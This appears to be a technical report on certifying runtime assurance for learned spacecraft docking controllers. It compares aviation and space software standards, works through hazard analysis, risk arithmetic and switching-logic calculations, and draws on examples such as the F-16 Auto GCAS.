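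Some of the most important provisions are recommendations, which the standard marks with "should" instead of "shall". They include preventing rapid switching back and forth, keeping the false alarm rate acceptable, and not using runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. An authority can make such recommendations mandatory. For instance, the FAA's *Part 23 Accepted Means of Compliance Based on ASTM Consensus Standards* (2026) accepts an ASTM guide on aircraft electrical loads only if "must" replaces "should" throughout.

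#### The machine-learning autopilot

One of the standard's non-mandatory appendices gives a worked example of a machine-learning autopilot. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, Mike Vukas, a software specialist at the FAA, contributed the example. The autopilot continues to learn in flight to improve its flying. If it attempts an unsafe manoeuvre, the runtime assurance intervenes with a fallback. The pilot is a second fallback and can disengage the autopilot or take the yoke.

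The network in the appendix's example keeps learning in flight, so nobody can test in advance the exact network that will be flying an hour later. That makes it a harder case than a docking network with frozen weights, though having a pilot makes it easier. An uncrewed spacecraft has no pilot, and its operators may be out of contact or too slow to help. The nearest equivalent is a space station crew member who can command a visiting vehicle to abort its approach but cannot fly it by hand. A spacecraft team that copied the appendix would lose most of the second layer, which depends on the pilot, and would need an automatic replacement if the authority insisted on two layers.

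Using the standard on a real aircraft also required additions. In *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, Hook and Skoog describe applying the 2017 edition to a drone with a maximum take-off weight of 115 pounds. They replaced the single monitor with several simple ones, for hazards such as hitting the ground or leaving permitted airspace, because these are easier to verify than one large one. A separate module gives priority to the monitor reporting the worst consequence. They also added a second switch for use when data integrity degrades, so that the monitors could keep working in an emergency. The 2021 edition provides for several monitors and an arbitrator between them, but its basic architecture still has one switch. A docking spacecraft with a failing range sensor would face the same data problem that led Hook and Skoog to add a second.

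#### Status

ASTM lists the 2021 edition of F3269 as active and has published no later one, although its rules call for a review every five years. The standard covers unmanned aircraft and could be extended to crewed aircraft and ground systems for aviation. No authority is known to have accepted it for spacecraft. Even for small aeroplanes, the FAA's November 2026 list of accepted ASTM standards is meant for traditional designs, and novel designs need separate evaluation. A spacecraft team can still propose F3269 as its method, but it must persuade the authority that each requirement makes sense in orbit.

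### NASA's 2023 recommendations

*Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023) recommends properties the protection should have instead of prescribing its parts. Brat and Pai call their recommendations preliminary and wrote them for civil aviation, mainly to inform the FAA and the committees that write standards. Brat works at NASA's Ames Research Center and Pai for a contractor there, but NASA projects are not obliged to follow the recommendations.

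Their general test is that the protection must be simple, benign, realisable, verifiable and dependable. "Simple" means easier to specify and validate than the function it watches, so a monitor that used a second large neural network to judge the first would fail. "Benign" means that the protection does only what its designers intended and does not interfere harmfully with the function it watches. A dangerous and unnecessary switch to the fallback would violate this. "Verifiable" means that engineers can show with high assurance that the implementation meets its specification. They recommend stating the safety properties precisely and, if possible, in formal logic.

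The most demanding recommendation is that developers verify that the fallback is correct and safe from any viable state the system could be in when the monitor detects a violation. For a docking vehicle, these states would include being low on propellant while rotating and closing on its client. The recommendations do not define "viable", so the applicant and the authority need to agree early on whether it includes, for instance, states in which a thruster has already failed.

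ASTM restricts the complex function to states where the protection works, whereas Brat and Pai want the fallback to handle all foreseeable operating conditions. The results can be the same if the applicant narrows the approved operating conditions. But ASTM's version lets the team openly exclude the last 5 metres, while under Brat and Pai's wording the team would have to show that the learned controller could never be operating there.

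Brat and Pai also give more attention to what the protection could do wrong. They say developers should identify how the monitor itself might contribute to hazards, check that the assumed operating conditions match the real ones, and record monitoring data for later analysis. They accept that a safety-critical monitor may raise more false alarms, and they want the monitor and fallback to survive whatever disables the guarded function.

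### Whether the network still needs assurance of its own

Brat and Pai compared their list with ASTM's and found that the two documents agree on most points. The documents disagree about the guarded function. ASTM allows a vehicle to use a guarded function that has never been through conventional development assurance, provided that the components around it have. Brat and Pai hold that runtime assurance does not remove any duty to assure the guarded function.

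ASTM's case for runtime assurance is partly practical. For some functions, developers cannot produce the evidence that conventional standards require, and some products come without source code. Runtime assurance also makes redesign cheaper, because a team can upgrade the complex function, or retrain a network, with little change to the approval.

The committee has also loosened its conditions for using runtime assurance. A marked-up comparison from ASTM shows that the 2017 edition described the architecture as intended for functions that would take more than reasonably practicable effort to certify conventionally. It called verifying them by conventional methods "too challenging". The 2021 edition dropped both passages. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to conventional assurance or in combination with it, so applicants can use it even for functions that they could reasonably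 certify conventionally.

The technical argument for relief is the same as the argument for runtime assurance. If the monitor correctly identifies which states are recoverable, a badly trained network makes the fallback act more often but can't push the vehicle past a safety limit.

Brat and Pai reply that the applicant has to show safety for the integrated system, because hazardous interactions may emerge between the parts and an assured network would be another barrier against them. For example, a docking network could stay within every distance and speed limit while burning the propellant needed for the retreat. A supporter of ASTM's approach would answer that the monitor should have been tracking propellant, and that this design fails the requirement for an available fallback. That is correct, but someone would have had to think of propellant beforehand. The disagreement is about whether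 engineers can list all the ways the network could defeat its protection. Few approvers would want to rely on such a list being complete near an occupied station.

They also cite ASTM's own advice against using runtime assurance to excuse a poor design. An assessor can only judge a design poor against some set of objectives, and they argue that the assurance objectives are that set. They add that, for machine learning in particular, some assurance problems remain unsolved even with runtime assurance.

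ASTM's ground-collision example is a system that takes control of an F-16 when a crash is imminent and returns control to the pilot once the terrain is clear. Hook and Skoog credited it with saving nine lives. The "unassured function" in this example is the pilot, whose licence ASTM describes as a form of pedigree, though an incomplete one. The best-known success of runtime assurance therefore protected a trained and examined operator who rarely needed it, so it is weak evidence that runtime assurance could make up for a controller that nobody had examined.

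Brat and Pai insist on this duty but deliberately leave the choice of techniques for fulfilling it to applicants and regulators. If the duty meant complete conventional assurance, no docking network could satisfy it, because an engineer cannot trace safety requirements to individual weights. ASTM recommends appropriate design, testing and validation of the complex function. Nagarajan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that designers need not treat the complex function as a complete black box and can take partial credit for whatever assurance it already has.

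A sensible applicant would therefore write requirements for the network, control the training data and software versions, test the frozen network across its approved operating conditions, and measure how often it triggers the monitor. The trigger rate matters to the safety argument even if one accepts ASTM's view.

### The software standards behind the verified parts

Each of the general software standards has a rule for software that guards other software, although none was written with runtime assurance in mind. Most also partly relax the requirements on the guarded software, which puts them between ASTM's position and Brat and Pai's.

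#### NASA

NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2D (2022), classify software by its use, with Class A for human-rated spacecraft and Class B for most other flight software. A companion standard, NASA-STD-8739.8B, gives the criteria for calling software safety-critical and assigns tasks to the assurance staff who check it. Software qualifies if hazard analysis shows that it can cause, contribute to, control or mitigate a hazard, or detect and correct a dangerous state. The monitor, switch and fallback clearly qualify. A docking network also qualifies because it can contribute to a collision, and the criteria do not exempt software that is protected by another component. NASA's binding rules are therefore closer to Brat and Pai's position than to ASTM's.

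For safety-critical code, testers must achieve complete modified condition/decision coverage, which means showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose a monitor triggers if the vehicle breaks any of the seventeen limits in the docking experiment by Arora and colleagues. One test with no limit broken and one for each limit broken alone would be enough, so testers would need 18 tests instead of the 131,072 needed to cover every combination. These tests check the monitor's logic but not the values of its limits, so a monitor with a maximum closing speed set ten times too high could pass all 18.

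NPR 7150.2D also caps the cyclomatic complexity of safety-critical components at 15 unless an authorized person grants a waiver. Cyclomatic complexity is a count of the independent paths through the code. A routine with seventeen separate "if" statements would have a complexity of 18 and exceed the cap, but a short loop through a table of limits would easily meet it. The loop that evaluates a neural network would also meet it, even if the network flies the spacecraft badly.

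Other requirements in the document suit the problem better. Safety-critical software must check the integrity of its inputs and outputs, respond to abnormal conditions in time to prevent a hazard, and be able to put the system into a safe state. A single software event must not set off an identified hazard. This would rule out an unguarded network that could cause a collision with one command. Brat and Pai recommend that teams building runtime assurance entirely in software use the considerations in NASA-STD-8739.8B on how software contributes to hazards.

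#### ECSS

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS) covers software engineering in ECSS-E-ST-40C and software product assurance in ECSS-Q-ST-80C. It sorts software into four criticality categories, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, down to D. Under rules in its related safety and dependability standards, a compensating provision can lower the category by one step. The provision can be hardware, other software or an operational procedure.

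The supplier must show that the provision works in all conditions, has enough time to act, and does not share a common-cause failure with the software it compensates for. If the provision is itself software, it takes the category of the worst consequence it prevents. The supplier cannot use an estimated probability of software failure to set the category, so evidence that a network rarely errs would not lower the category.

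A network whose error could destroy a crewed vehicle would therefore move from category A to B, while its software monitor and fallback stayed in A. This would relax the requirements only slightly, because category B still requires complete statement and decision coverage and verification by an independent third party. It mainly drops the automatic requirement for modified condition/decision coverage, which is easy to achieve for a network anyway. Moving from B to C would help more, because the customer and supplier can then agree on coverage targets.

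#### DO-178C and DO-333

DO-178C is the main standard for airliner software. It has five assurance levels, from A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, and an independent person must check that the developers have met 30 of them. Spacecraft authorities do not generally require DO-178C, but ASTM uses it as its example of conventional assurance.

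DO-178C's section on safety monitoring allows more relief than ECSS. The monitor must meet the level for the worst failure of the function it monitors, but the monitored function may drop to the level for loss of that function. If a wrong docking command would be catastrophic but a missed docking would be minor, the monitor would need Level A and the network only Level D. Level D has 26 objectives and requires neither structural coverage nor verification of detailed design requirements, so most of the objectives that a network cannot meaningfully satisfy no longer apply.

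To get this reduction, the applicant must show that the monitor will detect the intended faults under all necessary conditions and that the fault causing the hazard cannot also disable the monitor. The argument also requires that losing the network be harmless, which is true near another spacecraft only if the fallback works. A team therefore could not claim Level D for the network until it had proven its retreat manoeuvre.

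DO-333, the formal methods supplement, lets an applicant replace some reviews and tests with mathematical proof. The team could prove, for example, that the monitor selects exactly one source of commands for every possible input, whereas tests could cover only a sample of inputs. The team would have to use a notation with a precise meaning, justify that the method never reports a false property as true, and state its assumptions about the computer. It would also have to run some tests on the flight hardware, because a proof about the code would not reveal a faulty processor or a wrong connection. Proving that the fallback's code matches its specification would not show that the specified manoeuvre avoids the client, which is a question of orbital motion and belongs in the vehicle's safety analysis.

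### Rules for the learned part

Several organisations are writing guidance on assuring the network itself, but none of it is yet a standard that an applicant could comply with for a docking network trained by reinforcement learning.

The ECSS handbook on machine learning, ECSS-E-HB-40-02A (2024), is the only one of the main documents written for space. It describes how to develop a machine learning function and adapt verification and validation to it. Because the handbook is guidance, a supplier can use it to show good practice but cannot claim formal compliance. A customer could make parts of it binding by writing them into a contract.

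The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed its approach through a series of concept papers. The 2024 issue described "learning assurance", in which developers control and verify the data, the training and the finished model. For the risk that remains, one remedy EASA suggested was to monitor the output and, if necessary, bypass the AI and recover with a conventional backup. This is runtime assurance by another name, but EASA proposed it as a supplement to learning assurance, not a replacement, much as Brat and Pai recommend.

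Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that a new concept paper in June 2026 added reinforcement learning and "Level 3" systems, EASA's term for advanced automation. The binding rules are still at the proposal stage. EASA published its first proposal in November 2025, for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular parts of aviation. EASA's rules do not cover spacecraft, and even if they did, the first proposal would probably not cover a network that docks without a human involved.

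The most conventional standard in preparation is a joint draft by SAE International, which writes engineering standards, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. The draft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, would add a machine learning process alongside DO-178C. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation based on the seventh draft, explains the standard's central idea, the "machine learning constituent". This is a bounded package of one or more trained models and the data processing they need, which assessors treat as a single unit. The surrounding software still follows the existing standards. A deployed model counts as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified.

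The first issue of ED-324 will cover only models that were trained by supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer, and that stop learning before use. It also stops at Level C, so applicants cannot use it for a function whose failure would be severe enough to require Level A or B. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and publication has slipped from June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

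These limits exclude nearly all current docking networks because they were trained with reinforcement learning. Under the reasoning in DO-178C, a good monitor and fallback might lower the network's level to C or below, but they would not change how it was trained. A team could instead use supervised learning to train a network to copy the commands of a slow but reliable optimiser. That network might fit the draft's scope, and each training example would have a reference answer to check. The network can still go wrong in states that the examples did not include, so it would still need the monitor and fallback.

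### The requirements side by side

| Document | Monitor | Switch | Fallback | Learned controller | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTM, F3269-21 | Must detect that the vehicle will leave its safe state and select one source | Must obey only the monitor and pass one source, without harmful transients | Must have output ready, use assured data and respect the limits | Good design recommended; conventional assurance not required | Spacecraft; safety filters; integration of hardware and software |
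| Brat and Pai | Should be simple, benign, verifiable and as independent as possible | Should respond stably | Should be safe from any viable state in which it takes over | All assurance duties remain | Spacecraft; how to assure a network |
| NPR 7150.2D and NASA-STD-8739.8B | Safety-critical: full condition coverage, limited complexity, timely response | Same as the monitor | Same, and able to reach a safe state | Also safety-critical if it can contribute to a hazard | Criteria for trained weights; a runtime assurance architecture |
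| ECSS-E-ST-40C and ECSS-Q-ST-80C | Category of the worst consequence it prevents | Same as the monitor | Same as the monitor | One category lower if the protection qualifies | Criteria for trained weights |
| DO-178C and DO-333 | Level of the worst failure it guards against; formal proof can replace some tests | No separate rule; level from the safety assessment | No separate rule; level from the safety assessment | May drop to the level set by loss of its function | Trained weights; whether a manoeuvre is safe |
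| ECSS-E-HB-40-02A | No requirements | No requirements | No requirements | Guidance on development, verification and validation | Binding requirements of any kind |
| EASA's concept papers and proposed rules | Suggested where risk remains | No detailed rule | Conventional backup suggested where risk remains | Learning assurance | Spacecraft; final rules |
| SAE International and EUROCAE, draft ARP6983 / ED-324 | Left to existing standards | Left to existing standards | Left to existing standards | Assurance process for frozen, supervised models up to Level C | Spacecraft; reinforcement learning; Levels A and B |

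## Turning hazards into safety limits and assurance levels

Standards such as F3269 require an applicant to enforce safety limits and to match the assurance level to the severity of a failure, but the applicant must determine the limits and how severe each failure would be. Applicants do this through hazard analysis, which starts with unacceptable outcomes and works back to quantities that the spacecraft can measure.

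### From losses to limits

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method from Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen without any part breaking. This suits learned controllers because a network can run exactly as designed and still command a maneuver that causes a collision.

The team first lists the possible losses, such as a collision or a dead satellite. It then lists the hazards, which are states that lead to a loss if conditions are bad enough, and turns each hazard into a constraint that forbids it. Next it draws a diagram of which component commands which and what information comes back. For every command, the team asks what would happen if the component gave it in the wrong circumstances, failed to give it, gave it too early or too late, or continued it for too long or too short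 a time. The team calls each dangerous case an "unsafe control action", looks for its possible causes, and writes requirements to prevent them.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) was the first published use of STPA on a neural network with runtime assurance. It analysed a proposed flight test in which a network would steer a wingman aircraft into formation with a piloted leader. A safety filter would keep the wingman away from the leader and inside the test range, and a safety pilot on board could take over. One of the six hazards was losing the minimum separation from another aircraft. The matching constraint was to maintain that separation, which the filter would enforce as an inequality requiring the distance between the aircraft, minus the minimum, to stay at or above zero.

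A docking team could follow the same steps. But docking ends in contact, so in the last few metres limits on speed and alignment would have to replace the minimum distance.

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) sets limits for the attitude of a simulated inspection satellite, drawing on an earlier analysis of satellite operators' concerns. The battery and antenna limits below come from that paper. The other two limits illustrate what a docking vehicle would need.

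| Loss | Hazard | Limit that a monitor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | The vehicle is closing too fast to stop | Maximum closing speed at each range |
| Spent propellant | Too little remains for a retreat | Estimated propellant above the cost of a retreat, plus a reserve |
| Dead battery | The solar panels face away from the Sun for too long | Stored energy above 1 kilojoule |
| Lost contact | The antenna faces away from the Earth | Antenna within 90 degrees of the direction to the Earth |

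A safety filter cannot always enforce a limit as written. The filter McQuinn and colleagues used calculates how a small turn would change the margin to each limit. When the solar panels face away from the Sun, a small turn does not change the charging, so the filter cannot determine which way to turn. They solved this by requiring a larger energy reserve the further the panels point from the Sun. The monitor then acts earlier, while there is still enough energy for the turn.

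A vehicle can also satisfy every limit when it can no longer avoid breaking one. Suppose a spacecraft is 5 metres outside its keep-out zone and approaching at 1 metre per second, and its thrusters can slow it by at most 0.05 metres per second every second. It needs 10 metres to stop, so it will enter the zone. In their 2021 tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that obey the limits now from the smaller set of states that can go on obeying them. The monitor has to check that the spacecraft is in this smaller set, called the recoverable set, whose size depends on what the fallback can do.

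### What the protection itself can do wrong

In the aircraft analysis, the network's unsafe control actions were fairly predictable. For example, it might command a turn towards the leader because its training had not accounted for the limits, or send commands late because its clock had drifted from the filter's. Hobbs and colleagues asked the same questions about the filter and found more unsafe control actions. The table gives five of the filter's possible failures, with a docking equivalent for each.

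| Unsafe action by the protection | Possible cause in the aircraft test | Docking equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Commands a loss of separation | A faulty position report from either aircraft | A range sensor that reads 2 metres too long |
| Sends a command in the wrong units | One component sends feet per second and the next expects knots | A fallback that sends newtons to a thruster driver expecting a percentage |
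| Acts too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | A retreat that starts after the last moment when it would work |
| Sends no safe command | No safe command exists | Two limits that require opposite turns |
| Steers into a hazard outside its scope | The leader's jet wash | A retreat whose exhaust strikes the client's solar panels |

They also noticed that the crew could switch the filter off and then on again after the aircraft had broken a limit, a state the filter was not designed to handle. Their remedy was a check in the crew's interface before the filter restarts. A docking vehicle needs a similar check every time it hands control to the network, including the first.

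Many of the other remedies rely on the safety pilot. If the filter receives an unreasonable position, cannot find a safe command or sends nothing, the system alerts the pilot, who takes over. The pilot can also look out of the window, which provides information independent of the aircraft's sensors. As with ASTM's autopilot example, a docking team would need an automatic replacement for the pilot, and would also need another independent view of the client.

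The analysis identifies what could go wrong but doesn't estimate how often. Hobbs and colleagues call the detailed requirements early work and say designers must still set acceptable rates for missed detections and false alarms.

### Hard and soft limits, and conflicts between them

The vehicle must never break a hard limit but may break a soft one if it has no other option. In the aircraft test, separation was a hard limit. Staying out of the leader's jet wash was a soft limit, because crossing it quickly might do no harm, though lingering there could cause a loss of control. The filter would not enforce the soft limits. The designers planned to discourage violations during training, and the safety pilot would watch for any that remained.

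The satellite test in the 2026 framework by Hobbs and colleagues included a conflict of this kind. The network had to keep a sensor within 30 degrees of its assigned direction and at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the Sun's movement made it impossible to do both, and the network protected the sensor by turning it away from its target. The network made this correct choice because of its training, so the test gives no evidence about how runtime assurance would handle the conflict if a network chose wrongly.

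A team can build the ranking into a safety filter. McQuinn and colleagues added a "slack variable" to the antenna limit, which lets the filter relax that limit, but with a penalty so large that it does so only when no command would satisfy every limit. They chose the antenna because satellites talk to ground stations only at scheduled times. When they repeated one run with the slack on the Sun limit instead, the filter relaxed the Sun limit and the antenna kept its contact. A team using this method must choose at least one limit to have no slack.

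Slack on one limit did not resolve every conflict. Not counting the antenna limit, the satellite stayed within its limits in 98.32% of the 5,000 simulations that began within them. The other 84 runs broke at least one limit, and in about half of those the sensor pointed too close to the Sun. These failures occurred even though measurements were perfect and no controller was pushing the satellite towards a limit. When the filter found no solution, the simulation used the original command. In flight, that default would give the network control just when the filter could not find a safe command. A better default would be a fixed manoeuvre, chosen in advance as the least harmful.

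Suppose a docking vehicle must turn sharply to avoid its client, and the turn would sweep its camera across the Sun. If the camera only takes inspection pictures, the team should rank the Sun limit below collision avoidance, because a collision is much worse than a ruined camera. But if the monitor uses the same camera to track the client, the vehicle could lose track of the client as it retreats. The Sun limit is then part of the protection against collision, so the team cannot just rank it lower. It could add a second range sensor, or allow approaches only when no planned retreat would point the camera at the Sun. If the camera can survive a few seconds of direct sunlight, the team could also limit the exposure time instead of the angle.

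A conflict between two hard limits is harder to resolve, because ranking them cannot make it acceptable to break either. The team has to show that the vehicle never enters a state where the limits conflict, which may require a narrower approach corridor or a lower maximum speed.

### How Auto GCAS ranks its requirements

The designers of the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) ranked its requirements. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, an FAA-sponsored study of a version for light aeroplanes, list them in order as "do no harm", "do not interfere" and "prevent collisions", which puts the system's purpose last.

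The order makes sense because an aircraft is almost never in danger of hitting the ground, so a system that manoeuvred dangerously or needlessly would cause trouble on ordinary flights. It might also be switched off when a pilot needed it, since LeClair and colleagues report that pilots often ignore or disable collision avoidance systems that are prone to false alarms. The ranking also helps designers choose when these goals conflict. The system delays its pull-up if acting earlier would interrupt normal low flying, even though an earlier pull-up would be more certain to clear a mountain. The first rule excludes a more violent pull-up that would injure the pilot or overstress the aircraft.

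They distinguish a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts unnecessarily, from one that creates a danger where none existed. Only the dangerous kind breaks the first rule. The two are harder to separate in the last metre of a docking approach, where an unnecessary retreat could cause a collision.

The US Air Force's F-16s began to receive Auto GCAS in autumn 2014. Hobbs and colleagues describe a May 2016 flight over Arizona in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hook and Skoog count nine lives saved, but that figure leaves out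 how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily, which an approver would want to know. LeClair and colleagues provide stronger evidence, reporting that the system significantly reduced the rate of such crashes in military fighters.

The light-aeroplane version has a much shorter record. In 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, an experimental system produced few nuisance activations and avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in its software. Even 61 hours without a dangerous activation would show only, at 95% confidence, that such activations occur less than about once every 20 hours.

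A docking team should keep the first rule but probably swap the other two. Auto GCAS can wait to intervene because a trained pilot is usually flying well. There is less reason to defer to a learned controller, and an unnecessary interruption may only mean a second docking attempt. However, each retreat uses propellant, so frequent interruptions could leave the vehicle without enough for a retreat it needs. The team should count that as harm under the first rule, not just as interference.

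### The risk arithmetic

Suppose that an unprotected learned controller would break a safety limit on one approach in 100, and that the authority will tolerate one in 100,000. Let p be the probability that an approach needs the protection, and q the probability that the protection fails when needed. If the two are independent, the risk per approach is pq, so

$$q\le\frac{10^{-5}}{10^{-2}}=10^{-3}$$

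and the protection may fail on at most one demand in 1,000.

Now suppose that 2% of the unsafe commands come from a fault that also blinds the monitor, such as an error in a position estimate that both use. If c is this shared fraction, the risk becomes

$$R=p\,[\,c+(1-c)\,q\,]$$

Even if the protection never fails in any other way, R is 0.01 × 0.02, or 2 in 10,000, which is twenty times the target. Improving the monitor's code would not help, because the code is already working correctly, but on false information. To meet the target, the team would have to cut the shared fraction from 2% to 0.1%, or lower if the protection could also fail in other ways.

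The formula also leaves out approaches on which the protection intervenes unnecessarily. If it forces an unnecessary retreat on one approach in 20, and one in 1,000 of those retreats breaks a limit, this adds 5 in 100,000 to the risk, which alone is five times the target. A team that makes the monitor more sensitive to reduce missed detections could therefore increase the total risk.

The one-in-100 figure also needs evidence, because the protection's allowed failure rate depends on it. If a network breaks a limit in 10 of 1,000 simulated approaches, the best estimate of its violation rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound is about 1.7%. At that upper bound, the protection may fail on at most about one demand in 1,700. If unexpected lighting or an inaccurate thruster model made the violation rate in orbit five times higher than in the simulator, the total risk would also rise fivefold, even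 if the protection were unchanged.

One in 100 may also be optimistic. The docking policy of Arora and colleagues appears to have broken limits on roughly one time step in nine, so it might need protection on almost every approach. p would then be close to 1, and the protection alone would have to achieve one failure in 100,000. The team should measure p again after any retraining. It should also run the tests with the protection switched on, because an intervention can put the vehicle in states that were absent from the network's training, where the protection may have to intervene again.

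### What the arithmetic means for assurance levels

The standards set the monitor's assurance level by the worst consequence of a failure, so moderately careful development is not enough even if the monitor is allowed one failure in 1,000. Hardware can wear out at random, but a mistake in the monitor's logic will recur whenever the same conditions do, and those may be the conditions in which the network fails. The team can reasonably apply the one-in-1,000 allowance to sensors, processors and thrusters, but the code of the monitor, switch and fallback still needs the assurance level appropriate to a collision.

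The team can claim no credit for the network's good behaviour, set p to 1, and make the protection good enough to meet the target alone. Or it can claim the one-in-100 figure, which allows the protection to fail a hundred times as often. In that case the network's test results become safety evidence, and the team has to control the weights, the simulator and the test conditions accordingly.

A team might also try to make a failure in the protection less severe. LeClair and colleagues propose a design in which Auto GCAS sends its commands through an autopilot that allows only normal rates of manoeuvre. They argue that a single failure might then rate as low as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", but that it could easily escalate if the crew did not respond in time. A docking vehicle could similarly limit how long any thruster fires. But with no crew on board, it would need an automatic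 response to qualify for the lower severity rating.

The risk ratio, borrowed from aircraft collision avoidance, compares the risk with a protection system to the risk without it. By this measure, the docking protection is excellent, because it reduces the risk by a factor of 1,000. The comparison is fair for light aeroplanes, which fly whether or not they have Auto GCAS, but an unprotected learned controller should not be near another spacecraft. An approver should therefore compare the protected network with the conventional controller that would otherwise fly the mission.

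### The violation probability behind a limit

A vehicle can pass a monitor's yes-or-no check and still have some chance of breaking its limits. Carer and Abdin (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inspection Viewpoint Sequencing for On-Orbit Servicing via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that runtime assurance filters certify safety for an assumed model without a stated limit on the probability of violation the designer will tolerate. In one of their examples, a planned transfer passes 29.8 metres from the centre of the target satellite, at the edge of the keep-out sphere. When they added navigation and thruster errors, the spacecraft had a 62% probability of entering the sphere.

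Their alternative makes the tolerated probability a setting. They trained a network to choose a sequence of camera positions around a navigation satellite, subject to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\right]\le\varepsilon$$

where T is the number of transfers, c_t is 1 if transfer t enters the keep-out sphere and 0 otherwise, and ε is the risk budget. Training raises the penalty for violations when they exceed the budget and relaxes it when they do not. Carer and Abdin tried budgets from 1% to 20%, and the network stayed within them. It broke the limit less than half as often as deterministic planning with a fixed extra margin, and saw about as much of the satellite.

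The objection is sound, but this network could not replace a monitor. The budget applies to the average transfer, so an inspection with ten transfers and a 1% budget could have nearly a 10% chance of at least one violation. Entering a keep-out sphere does not always mean hitting the satellite, but these rates are far above one in 100,000, and they come from simulation.

The better response is to state the probability behind each deterministic limit. Satellite operators already manage collision risk in orbit this way. The ISO guidance *Space systems — Identifying, evaluating and avoiding collisions between orbiting objects* (2026) covers methods for estimating the probability of a collision and thresholds for taking action.

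Suppose a docking monitor's distance measurements have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. If the monitor triggers 1.5 metres before the limit, there is about one chance in 1,000 that the vehicle has already crossed it. A margin of 2.1 metres reduces this to about one in 100,000. The monitor checks the same simple inequality in both cases. The designers would add further distance for delays and braking.

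The second figure is much less certain than the first because it depends on very rare errors. A camera that mistakes one part of the client for another could produce errors of several metres far more often than a normal distribution predicts. The team should therefore record the distribution assumed for each margin and compare it with the errors measured in flight.

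## Designing and verifying the switching logic

At every control step, the switching logic decides whether the learned controller may fly the spacecraft for one more step. The fallback takes time to act, and the learned controller's commands keep moving the spacecraft until it does. The switching logic therefore has to check whether the spacecraft could have left the recoverable set by the time the fallback's thrust takes effect, not only whether it is in the set now.

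### The switching condition

Let R be the recoverable set and τ the longest possible delay between a measurement and the first effective thrust from the fallback. The network may keep control only while

$$\Phi_\tau(\hat{x}+e,\;u,\;w)\in\mathcal{R}\quad\text{for all } e\in E,\;u\in U,\;w\in W$$

Here x̂ is the estimated state, e is any error the estimate may contain, u is any sequence of commands the thrusters could execute during the delay, and w is any outside disturbance. Φ_τ gives the state τ seconds later. If any combination of e, u and w takes the vehicle out of R, the monitor switches to the fallback immediately. The vehicle must also stay within its safety limits throughout the delay, because it could cross the corner of a keep-out zone and leave before the delay ends.

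This condition assumes the worst command, whatever the network proposes. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses a less cautious condition, in which the monitor hands over control only if the proposed command would take the vehicle out of the recoverable set within one time step. The paper gives three ways to check this. The designers can shrink the recoverable set by the greatest distance the vehicle could move in one step, which amounts to assuming the worst command. The monitor can instead simulate one step, if the vehicle's motion is predictable, or calculate every state the vehicle could reach in that step.

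A monitor that reads the network's command can wait longer before switching than one that assumes the worst possible command. However, it requires additional proof that the monitor accounts for earlier commands still on their way to the thrusters and that nothing can alter a command after the check.

### A straight-line approach

Suppose a spacecraft is closing on a keep-out boundary at 0.2 metres per second, and its thrusters can accelerate it by 0.005 metres per second squared in either direction. That would take one newton on a 200-kilogram vehicle. The fallback simply brakes to a stop. With perfect measurements and an instant response, it needs

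$$\frac{v^2}{2a}=\frac{0.2^2}{2\times 0.005}=4\text{ m}$$

and takes 40 seconds.

If we add a 2-second delay during which the network thrusts towards the client, the vehicle covers 0.2 × 2 + ½ × 0.005 × 2² = 0.41 metres and speeds up to 0.21 metres per second. Braking from that speed takes 0.21² ÷ 0.01 = 4.41 metres, so the total is 4.82 metres.

The measurements may also be wrong. If the speed estimate could be 0.02 metres per second too low, the vehicle may actually be closing at 0.22 metres per second. It then covers 0.45 metres during the delay, reaches 0.23 metres per second and needs 5.29 metres to brake. If it could also be half a metre closer than estimated, the total comes to 6.24 metres.

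Finally, suppose that one of two braking thrusters has failed, which halves the deceleration to 0.0025, while the thrusters that push towards the client still work. The braking distance doubles to 10.58 metres and the total becomes 11.53 metres. In general, the monitor must hand over when the measured distance falls to

$$D=\epsilon_d+(v+\epsilon_v)\tau+\tfrac{1}{2}a\tau^2+\frac{(v+\epsilon_v+a\tau)^2}{2b}$$

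where ε_d and ε_v are the largest errors in distance and speed, a is the strongest acceleration towards the client, and b is the weakest braking the team is willing to assume.

The squared term dominates, so D depends mostly on speed. Halving the closing speed to 0.1 metres per second cuts D from 11.5 to 4.1 metres. A perfect speed sensor would shorten D by 1.8 metres, while a perfect range sensor would shorten it by only half a metre.

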